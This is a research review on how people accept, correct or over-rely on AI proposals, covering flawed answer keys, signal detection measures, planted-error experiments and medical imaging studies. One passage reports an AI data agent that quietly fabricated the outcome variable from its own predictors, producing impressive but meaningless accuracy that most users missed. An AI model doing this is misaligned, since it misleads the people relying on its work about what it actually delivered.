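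Using a different model to make the answer key doesn't fully solve the problem. Llama 3.1, another language model, scored 0.44 against the labels people made alone but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The two models apparently interpreted some themes similarly to each other but differently from people.

The same circularity can arise in ordinary correction work. If the Polish emotion project tested its model against the labels that annotators had corrected, every model error they had overlooked would count as correct. A hospital has the same problem if it tests its outlining software on approved outlines that began as the software's drafts.

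Some teams build keys this way on purpose. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, shows reviewers a model's candidate labels while they build a "trusted reference set", then uses that set to decide which models may grade automatically. To keep reviewers from accepting labels too easily, it makes them select a label from the list instead of clicking to approve one. This may not help much, because annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text also had to select every label themselves and still chose more than 80% of the suggestions.

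A blind check offers better protection. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which presents a system for checking facts in peer reviews, used GPT-5.5 to decide whether certain errors found by experts were factual. GPT-5.5 was also one of the systems tested, so the key could have favoured it. Two of the researchers therefore repeated 178 of these decisions without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model (kappa 0.76 and 0.77) slightly more than with each other (0.70). When their labels were used as the key, the differences between the paper's system and GPT-5.5 remained small and non-significant, so the model's labels had given it no clear advantage.

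### When the AI is better than the key

A poor key can also make a good AI look bad. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct the boxes a detection model drew around cars, cyclists and other objects in street scenes. The images came from KITTI, a public dataset for research on self-driving cars. The researchers knew that many of KITTI's own boxes were missing or badly placed, so three of them made a new key for the 97 images. It had 955 boxes instead of 566, mainly because they added cars that were far away or partly hidden.

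Some participants saw only the model's boxes. Others also saw colours marking the boxes where the model's position estimate was uncertain. The table shows the average overlap (IoU) with the new key.

| Boxes | Average IoU with the new key |
|---|---|
| Original dataset labels | 84.7% |
| Model's proposals | 86.9% |
| Proposals corrected without colours | 88.3% |
| Proposals corrected with colours | 89.0% |

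The AI's proposals were better than the dataset's labels, and human correction improved them further. If the original labels had been the answer key, someone who replaced every proposal with the dataset's box would have scored perfectly while making the boxes less accurate on average.

The model had learned from other KITTI images with the same kind of labels. It could still be more accurate than those labels, probably because random errors in the position of a box partly cancel out over many training examples. But if the labellers had made a consistent error, such as always drawing boxes too wide, the model would have learned to make it too.

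The new key also has weaknesses. The research team made it and doesn't report whether the annotators could see the model's boxes. Seeing them would have favoured the model. However, the annotators seem to have started from the original boxes and corrected them, which should have favoured the original labels.

The colours' benefit is less certain than that of correction, because it was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for the quality of the model's boxes on each image (p = 0.136). The colours did change which boxes people edited. Without them, people were more likely to edit boxes whose predicted position had low uncertainty, although those with high uncertainty needed more correction.

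Checking AI models' answers has also exposed errors in answer keys written by experts. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of AI on research problems in theoretical physics, the researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The experts later found subtle errors in their own solutions, and all of the disputed answers matched the corrected versions. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) examined 46 texts on which GPT-4o, o3-mini or both disagreed with the human labels. The human label was wrong in 28.6% of o3-mini's supposed errors and 41.9% of GPT-4o's.

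Both projects looked for errors where an AI disagreed with the key. This is efficient, but it misses errors that the AI shares, so the corrections can raise the AI's score but never lower it. To find the shared errors, someone also has to check a sample of the answers on which the AI and the key agree.

Disagreement with the answer key is also weak evidence by itself that the key is wrong, even when several models give the same answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests for language models, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer, but it differed from the key. In a check of about 1,000 of these questions, the key was right in 65.4% and the models in 23.8%. The rest were unclear, or both answers were wrong.

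*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) takes a more selective approach, flagging questions on which stronger models disagree with the answer key more often than weaker models do. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others.

### When people dispute what counts as correct

For some tasks, the answer key records something different from what people judge. In the news experiment, 124 people each labelled three snippets as left, centre or right, first alone and then after seeing GPT-4o's label and explanation. Their agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61.3% to 71.8%. The number of answers that matched the key stayed at 173 of 372 (47%), because 19 answers changed to the key's label and 19 changed from it to another.

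These changes mostly followed GPT-4o. When GPT-4o's label matched the key, people changed 16 answers to the key's label and one away from it. When GPT-4o's label didn't match, they changed three answers to the key's label and 18 away from it. Their confidence rose by about the same amount in both cases. Judged by this key, they were poor at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

But the key labels each snippet with the political leaning that AllSides, a website that rates news outlets, assigns to the snippet's publisher. A conservative newspaper can print a neutral paragraph about a court ruling, and a reader who labels it "centre" would be marked wrong even though that label may fit the text. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues therefore say nobody can tell whether people relied on GPT-4o too much "without a defensible benchmark".

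That is perhaps too cautious, given their own check of the key. Two trained researchers labelled the 60 articles independently. One matched the publisher's label on 90% of them and the other on 82%, although both used "centre" more often than it appears in the key. If most of the publishers' labels fit the text, most of the 18 moves away from the key were probably mistakes.

The key can differ more from the person's task when it records a real-world outcome. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that many decision tools predict a proxy, an easily recorded outcome that stands in for the one people care about. For example, an American child welfare tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have reported overriding it partly because they are judging whether the child is in danger now. If a child is in danger but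 never enters foster care, a study that uses the tool's outcome as its key will count a justified override as under-reliance.

A similar mismatch arises in court, where risk scores are often high for young defendants because youth is associated with re-arrest, but some judges treat youth as a reason for leniency. Agreement between a judge and a tool can also mislead. If both predict a new offence and the police then arrest the person without good reason, the answer key counts both as right even though there was no offence.

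Guerdan, Holstein and Wu describe two further problems with keys that come from past decisions. First, a decision can change the outcome. If a social worker steps in and prevents abuse, the records show no abuse, and a model trained on them rates similar families as low-risk. A worker who later steps in against the model's advice then appears to under-rely on it. Second, decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, since only people who received a loan can default on it.

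These problems matter less in experiments on house prices or the nutrients in a meal, where the recorded answer is close to what people are trying to estimate. Such experiments may therefore be weak evidence about how people rely on AI in courts or child welfare offices. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier experiments on human-AI decisions and found that only a small fraction examined factors related to the gap between the recorded answer and what people are trying to estimate.

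An organisation that sees "under-reliance" may press its staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing. But the argument can also excuse bad judgement, since anyone who overrides a correct prediction can claim to have considered something broader. One way to test such a claim is to have people record their reasons before the outcome is known, then check their overrides against several outcomes. For child welfare, these could include injuries treated in hospital as well as placement in foster care.

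Some items have more than one reasonable answer, so even a careful key with only one answer per item will be misleading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that rate text in place of people. Suppose a person and a model both think a comment could reasonably count as toxic or not toxic. If each has to choose one label, they may choose differently and appear to disagree, although they hold the same view.

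The researchers propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models on rating toxicity, the model chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs. In correction work, a key that lists every acceptable answer would show which changes fix an error and which replace one acceptable label with another.

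## Why people leave a proposal unchanged

An annotator who submits an AI's label unchanged may have checked it carefully or may never have read it, and the log looks the same either way. An answer key can show whether the label is right, but not why the annotator accepted it.

There are at least seven possible reasons. The table lists what else we would expect to see if each one applied.

| Reason for leaving the proposal | Time spent | If editing becomes effortless | On wrong proposals |
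|---|---|---|---|
| Checked it and found it right | Long enough to examine the item | Little change | Corrects most of them |
| Trusts the AI | Short | Little change | Accepts them until something lowers the trust |
| Anchored on it | Can be long | Little change | Corrects in the right direction, but not far enough |
| Saving effort | Short, even without a deadline | More edits | Accepts more of those that are laborious to fix |
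| Under time pressure | Short, but longer once the deadline is gone | Somewhat more edits | Catches more when given more time |
| Feels expected to accept | Short or long | Little change | Accepts them, but gives a different answer in private |
| Has no better idea | Can be long | Little change | Accepts errors that take missing knowledge to spot |

Several reasons can apply at once. A radiologist at the end of a shift may trust the software, be unsure what a structure on the scan is, and want to go home. Experiments that change one condition at a time are therefore more informative than logs.

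### When correcting takes effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effort explanation on 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables and marked each suggested figure as correct or incorrect. The experiment varied three things at random:

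- Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

The results cover the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Workers who had to supply the right figure let more wrong suggestions through, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics.

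Beck and colleagues say that the requirement reduced people's engagement, but wrongful rejections must also have fallen, by roughly five points or more, because accuracy rose by two points even though workers missed more errors. The extra work seems to have discouraged unfounded objections as well as justified ones, perhaps because people who looked for the right figure sometimes found that the AI's was already correct.

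The bonus made no meaningful difference, and workers who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching errors later. Workers spent about the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), and their right and wrong answers both took 55 seconds. People who were slower overall caught more errors, but they also rejected more right suggestions. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the same mistakes people would have made alone.

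In that experiment, only people who rejected a suggestion had to do extra work. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), some students had to do extra work whether they accepted or rejected. Students at an American university drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggested revisions from a language model, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who only had to click "accept" or "reject" adopted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Students who had to write a reason for every decision adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones.

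The decisions improved much more than the drop in overall agreement, from about 73% to 64%, would suggest. But many of the written reasons were superficial, so having to stop may have helped as much as the reasoning did. By contrast, Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing tools typically present a long list of revisions and offer to apply them all, so accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the revisions takes many.

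Asking people why they accept drafts is an unreliable way to measure the role of effort. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people most often named urgency as their reason for wanting an AI draft, but the effort a message required best predicted what they chose. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), however, which tested a tool for reviewing scientific literature, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept the tool's summaries without further checking. Those who expected to save more time were more willing to do so.

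Time pressure and a habit of saving effort are easy to confuse because both lead people to accept a proposal quickly. Time pressure may have made the pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues rely more on the AI. A team can tell the two causes apart by removing the deadline. People who were short of time should then check more, while people who wanted to save effort should still finish quickly.

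### Trust, anchoring and the word "compliance"

Some papers use "compliance" for any decision that matches the AI's, even if the person judged the proposal on its merits. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way and treats it as a proxy for trust. In its study, 272 people were asked to predict whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time, and a control group that never saw its predictions was right 78% of the time. Because the answers were yes or no, the control group must have matched the AI in at least 58% of cases, and this definition would count those matches as compliance.

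The study is more useful where it separates right advice from wrong. Some participants saw how confident the AI was in each prediction. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, they followed wrong advice more often when the AI's confidence was high and less often when it was low. We would expect trusting people to behave this way, since they had no independent way to spot the error and relied on the displayed confidence. Seeing the confidence still helped them overall, and their accuracy was 82.5%.

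Questionnaires also link trust to acceptance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI accepted more of its answers (r = 0.57), although the AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one moral judgement by an AI, with its reasoning. Agreement with the judgement and trust in the system correlated even more strongly (r = 0.82), and people who gave higher ratings on either were less likely to report an error in the reasoning.

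That could mean people who like a conclusion stop looking for mistakes, or that finding a mistake makes them like the conclusion less. The questions always came in the same order, with the one about errors first, so the answers may also have influenced each other. The effect of tone is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned the tone at random. When the AI's reasoning sounded confident, people reported fewer errors, but their agreement and trust stayed about the same, so measuring trust alone would not have shown that they were scrutinizing the reasoning less.

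Anchoring doesn't require trust, since a person can doubt a draft and still end up close to it. Agudo and colleagues found small average shifts in judgements of guilt, which look more like anchoring than like people fully accepting the AI's answer. To rule out trust, researchers can tell participants that the starting value is arbitrary. If answers still cluster around that value, belief in the AI can't be the cause.

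### Do sceptics make better checkers?

Beck and colleagues also surveyed participants' attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. People with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones. They were more accurate overall, and Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

The evidence on attitudes is limited because only 1,230 of the 2,784 workers completed the survey. Those who didn't complete it performed much like the people who were favourable to AI, which suggests that respondents and non-respondents may have differed in other ways too.

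Four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Accepting everything would have scored only 43%, so sceptics had an advantage. Suppose a sceptic catches an extra 10% of the wrong suggestions but also rejects an extra 5% of the right ones. With four wrong suggestions in seven, the sceptic gains 3.6 points of accuracy. If only one suggestion in ten were wrong, the same habits would lower accuracy by 3.5 points. A company that hired sceptics to check a very accurate AI might therefore get worse results.

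### Social pressure and having no better idea

People who accept a proposal because a supervisor expects it should answer differently when nobody is watching. A team could test this by collecting some answers anonymously. Social pressure can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often when they were made more concerned about their image. Their performance fell, because the AI was known to be 85% accurate and their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time.

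Not knowing enough to spot an error is a better documented reason. The workers in the emissions experiment caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the annotation rules. More time or less trust would not necessarily have helped them catch those errors.

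In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles before and after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, the students least confident in their initial answer adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time, while the most confident did so 35.9% of the time. This suggests that many adopted the AI's answer because they didn't have a better one. It doesn't show that they relied on the AI appropriately, since a confident person can be wrong.

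An AI's answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which a total of 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI almost always got wrong.

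In the experiment closest to correction work, the AI's answer appeared automatically. People declined to answer 35% of the questions without it and 1% with it. When correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost money, those shares were 39% and 7%. In another experiment, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. A correction tool that offers only "accept" and "edit" gives someone who doesn't know the answer no way to record that.

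### When confidence and trust rise without accuracy

The puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues also separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could revise their answer and their confidence each time.

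| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, by a small but statistically significant amount. A team that judged the explanations by how sure people felt would conclude that they had worked, even though they had not improved accuracy.

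*Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch between trust and accuracy. Before some operations, software aligns an X-ray image with a 3D scan of the patient, and a person has to decide whether the alignment is good enough. The AI alone was right 76% of the time. Participants were right 54.7% of the time alone, 71% with the AI's verdict and 68% with a verdict and an explanation, but they rated their trust higher when they had the explanation.

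The study shows that higher trust ratings are no evidence of better decisions, but it doesn't show that explanations reduce accuracy. Its five participants each judged 12 alignments per condition, and the researchers reweighted the results to match how often each kind of case occurs. If the cases were evenly divided among the kinds, 15 judgements account for more than half of each accuracy figure. Changing one of those judgements would move that figure by 3.6 points, more than the gap between 71% and 68%.

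In another experiment, explanations helped people accept more of an AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%. Written arguments may be easier to check against a logic question than against a visual puzzle, although the experiments also used different AI models.

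### Expertise, values and willingness to rely

Trust differs from the ability to check, and *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Twenty professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will quit, with help from an AI agent. The data didn't record who had quit. Unless the user intervened, the agent made up this information from the same variables it then used to make predictions, so the model's accuracy was high but meaningless. Fifteen people produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who submitted them noticed it.

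Participants who had trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results (correlation 0.68), but their results were no better. Low trust didn't prevent reliance. The least trusting participant, a designer with little data experience, kept reading the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Her reading time would have looked like careful checking in a log.

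Experts understood their models better on average, but three of the eight scored zero on understanding, and Ma and colleagues describe such experts as delegating heavily. People's accounts of their own involvement were also unreliable. Seven of the 12 novices claimed to keep more control than the researchers observed, and none claimed less. Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses. With one sceptical expert in the sample, they can't separate the effects of trust and expertise.

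People may also rely on an AI because it seems to share their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. A questionnaire about values determined which option each person should favour. Participants then chose which of three AI advisers they would ask:

- 40% of choices went to the adviser that argued from the person's values but recommended the opposite option.
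- 31% went to the one that matched both the person's values and the favoured option.
- 29% went to the one that recommended the favoured option for other reasons.

So agreement with the decision was not the main thing people wanted from advice. The preference disappeared when they chose advisers for new tasks. In those choices, they declined to use any AI 12% of the time when it would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The choices were hypothetical and had no correct answers, so they are weak evidence of how people treat a draft that is already on the screen.

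If a tool is voluntary and the people who would have changed its drafts most avoid it, the remaining users will show higher agreement even if nobody has become more trusting. People with the strongest value preferences chose to write the message without an AI draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest.

### When leaving the proposal alone is reasonable

Accepting a proposal unchanged can still be reasonable. People often have good reason to trust the AI, nobody can check everything, and a person who can't spot a mostly accurate AI's errors does best by accepting all its proposals. Marcoccia and colleagues say that following AI advice is usually rational, so they had to use wrong advice to study deference as a problem.

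Checking also has a price. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who understood their work well had finished 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. To see whether checking is worthwhile, let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the chance that a check fixes a wrong one, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. Then:

errors avoided per check = pd − (1 − p)s

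Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer fixes 60% of the errors but makes 2% of the correct proposals wrong. Each check then prevents a net 0.011 errors on average. At two minutes per check, it takes about three hours to prevent one error. That is probably too long for an emotion label but well worth it for a tumour outline. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer prevents an error about every 19 minutes.

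The defence therefore depends on numbers that an agreement score doesn't contain. The experiments above differ widely in how well they support it.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behzad and colleagues, predictions only | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Cho and colleagues, without explanations | 54.7% | 76% | 71% |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles (second study) | 24.6% | 60% | 53.5–60.5% |
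| Cohen and colleagues, logic questions with explanations | not measured | 60% | 72.5% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, second experiment, no money at stake | 28% | almost always wrong | 10% |

Deferring to the AI was reasonable for the X-ray alignments and the visual puzzles, where the AI was much better than people alone. It would have barely improved the income predictions. On the logic questions, students who accepted every AI answer would have scored 12.5 points lower than students did by reading the explanations.

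Whether people should follow an AI's proposal depends on who is right when the two disagree, which the AI's overall accuracy doesn't show. In the first puzzle study, the interface gave the AI's accuracy as about 76%. The reported percentages imply that it was right in only 108 of the 206 cases (52%) where it disagreed with a student's first answer. The students got 50% of those cases right, so following the AI every time would have been slightly better than what they did, but by much less than the stated accuracy suggests.

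Earned trust should also depend on the AI's record. In the emissions experiment, the attitudes that predicted missed errors were about AI in general, and people had reported them a week before they saw the tool, so the attitudes can't have been based on its record. Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make the workers more careful, although they received no feedback and may not have recognised the errors.

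Anyone who defends a high acceptance rate as justified trust needs to show how accurate the AI and the people are on current cases when each works alone, who is right when they disagree, how much work checking takes, and how much harm missed errors do. They also need to show that people accept fewer proposals when the AI gets worse. If everyone accepts every proposal, nobody will notice that the AI has got worse, so someone still has to check a random sample independently.

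## Comparing how people treat right and wrong proposals

It is often hard to establish why someone accepts an AI's proposals, but researchers can measure whether the person treats right proposals differently from wrong ones. To do this, they compare the share of right proposals the person accepts with the share of wrong ones the person accepts.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Two reviewers, P and Q, each accept 80 of its answers.

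| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 68% |

P corrects 12 errors and spoils 8 right answers, while Q corrects 4 and spoils 16. Q accepts right and wrong proposals at the same rate, so a proposal Q accepts is no more likely to be right than one Q rejects.

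If a is the share of proposals that are right, R the acceptance rate for right ones and W the rate for wrong ones, then:

agreement = aR + (1 − a)W

accuracy on yes/no questions = aR + (1 − a)(1 − W)

The more often the AI is right, the less the agreement score depends on W, the share of wrong proposals that people accept. If 95% of proposals are right, a reviewer who catches every error and one who catches none differ by only five percentage points of agreement, provided they accept right proposals equally often. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance also separate right proposals from wrong ones, but they cover only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI.

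### Discrimination and willingness to accept

In the 1950s, engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory, partly to describe how radar operators pick out aircraft from noise. The theory also applies to people who check an AI's proposals.

The theory assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of how right it is. Right proposals look better on average, but some look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, the impressions from right proposals form a bell curve, and those from wrong proposals form another with the same spread but a lower centre. The reviewer accepts every proposal whose impression is above some threshold.

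The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures discrimination, the reviewer's ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones. The threshold's position reflects the reviewer's general willingness to accept proposals. A reviewer who lowers the threshold accepts more proposals of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

To calculate d′, we convert each acceptance rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The function z(p) gives the point below which a share p of the curve lies, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.4) = −0.25. Then:

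d′ = z(R) − z(W)

willingness = (z(R) + z(W)) ÷ 2

Textbooks usually report willingness with the opposite sign and call it the criterion, c. P has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and a willingness of 0.51. Q has a d′ of 0 and a willingness of 0.84. Q is therefore more willing to accept proposals than P, although both accept 80 of them.

The next table keeps P's d′ and the same AI but moves the threshold.

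| Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 68.9% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 40% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| 95% | 54% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| 99% | 79% | 94.9% | 83.5% |

Agreement rises by 26 points when only the reviewer's willingness to accept proposals changes. Between the second row and the last, it rises by 15 points while accuracy hardly changes, because the reviewer accepts more right answers but also almost twice as many wrong ones. The simple difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong proposals would be misleading here, since it falls from 50 points to about 20 even though the reviewer is just as good at telling them apart.

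The best threshold for accepting a proposal depends on how often the AI is right. With this AI, a reviewer as discriminating as P does best by accepting about 87% of proposals, which is more than the share that are right. If only half of the proposals were right, the same reviewer would do best by accepting half of them, and would judge 78% of all proposals correctly.

d′ is infinite if someone accepts every right proposal or rejects every wrong one, so researchers often add half a case to each count before calculating it. Pooling data from different people can also make d′ too low. If one reviewer has the acceptance rates in the first row of the table and another has those in the last row, each has a d′ of 1.5, but their average rates give a d′ of 1.2.

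### Highlighting that raised acceptance of both kinds

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether people handle an AI's answers better when they can see how uncertain it is. The researchers gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links and search the web before deciding yes or no.

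A quarter of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or a heatmap that coloured uncertain words red. The table gives the results, with d′ and willingness calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Willingness | Accuracy |
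|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 0.69 | 64.8% |

Highlighting words raised agreement significantly, from 67.4% to 73.0%, but did not significantly change accuracy. Acceptance rose by 5.9 points for right answers and 5.6 points for wrong ones, and half of the answers were wrong, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. A team that treated agreement as the goal would still have chosen this display.

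The small rise in d′ is not good evidence of better discrimination, because Villavicencio and colleagues also report slightly different acceptance rates that give a small fall. Those rates are 82.0% and 47.2% without a display (d′ = 0.99) and 88.1% and 58.3% with highlighted words (d′ = 0.97). Willingness rises in both sets. One possible reason is that uncoloured words look safe, although a model can be confident and wrong.

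The same shift could be useful with a better AI. If people reacted as they did here, highlighting would raise accuracy by nearly five points when 90% of the AI's answers were right, and lower it by more than three points when only 20% were right.

Agreement can also stay about the same while other behavior changes. The score for the whole answer barely affected how often people agreed with the AI, but they accepted fewer right answers and more wrong ones. This may be due to chance, since the difference in accuracy was not significant. People who saw uncertainty for each reasoning step followed links and searched the web less often than those who saw none, but agreed with the AI about as often.

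By contrast, students who had to write a reason for each decision about a suggested revision agreed with the AI less often than those who only clicked, but their acceptance rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3.

### Planting errors on purpose

Measuring how people treat wrong proposals requires knowing which proposals are wrong. A team can have experts identify the AI's own errors, but a good AI makes few. The alternative is to plant errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The system gave 120 scores across 12 videos.

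The experiment had five steps:

1. Twelve experts with teaching experience watched the videos and gave their own scores without seeing the AI's.
2. The researchers replaced 34 of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original and at most three per video.
3. They screened the planted errors and kept those that an expert could verify from the video and on which there was a clear consensus. This left 26, of which 9 were too high and 17 too low.
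4. The experts saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.
5. The researchers compared the ratings of the 26 planted errors with those of 80 untouched scores that were within one point of the reference.

The experts' agreement ratings averaged 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. Dong and colleagues summarise the difference with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen rating of a planted error is lower than a randomly chosen rating of a correct score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The experts' AUC was 0.77.

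An AUC uses the whole rating scale, so it doesn't depend on what counts as rejection. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as rejection, the experts accepted 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the planted errors, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They were as willing as P to accept right proposals but caught fewer errors.

Participants noticed large errors more often than small ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also caught scores that were too high (51%) more often than scores that were too low (40%).

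One researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased the scores in the AI's favour. But the AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.78 with four other references based only on the experts' first scores.

The experts changed 17% of their own scores where the AI was right and 21% where it showed a planted error. After planted errors, 17% of the changes moved towards the wrong score, which is about 11 of 312 ratings in total. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But an expert who has already given a sensible score has no reason to change it when the AI shows a wrong one.

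In correction work, the AI's proposal is the default, so an expert who notices an error but does nothing leaves it in the final answer. Researchers testing such work should therefore plant errors in the AI's proposals and score what people submit. When more than two answers are possible, they should also record whether people replaced the error with the right answer.

When the proposal is an outline or a number, the test can measure how much of the error is left. If a researcher moves one edge of a bladder outline outwards by 10 mm and the doctor moves it back by 6 mm, 40% of the error is left. A simple count of acceptances and rejections would record this as one or the other, depending on the cut-off.

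### Wrong suggestions in mammography and radiography

Errors that look like real AI output can badly mislead specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right rating 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

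Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The accuracy figures don't give the exact acceptance rate for wrong suggestions, because the rating scale has more than two categories.

The gap between 80% and 20% measures the AI's influence only if the radiologists would have done equally well on both sets of images without the AI. Sánchez (2026) includes the experiment among nine key studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, and concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large the effects are.

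In a more recent study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recorded people's judgments before showing them the AI's diagnosis. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a pathology such as a fracture. They collected the data in 2021 and chose an AI that had done well in the laboratory but poorly on clinical images. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Each participant received three of these examinations at random and judged them first from the images alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

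| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, everyone | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Because the question was yes or no, these figures also show how often people matched the AI. The share who matched it rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when its diagnosis was right, and from 37.7% to 42.5% when it was wrong. The AI therefore seems to have influenced people more when it was right.

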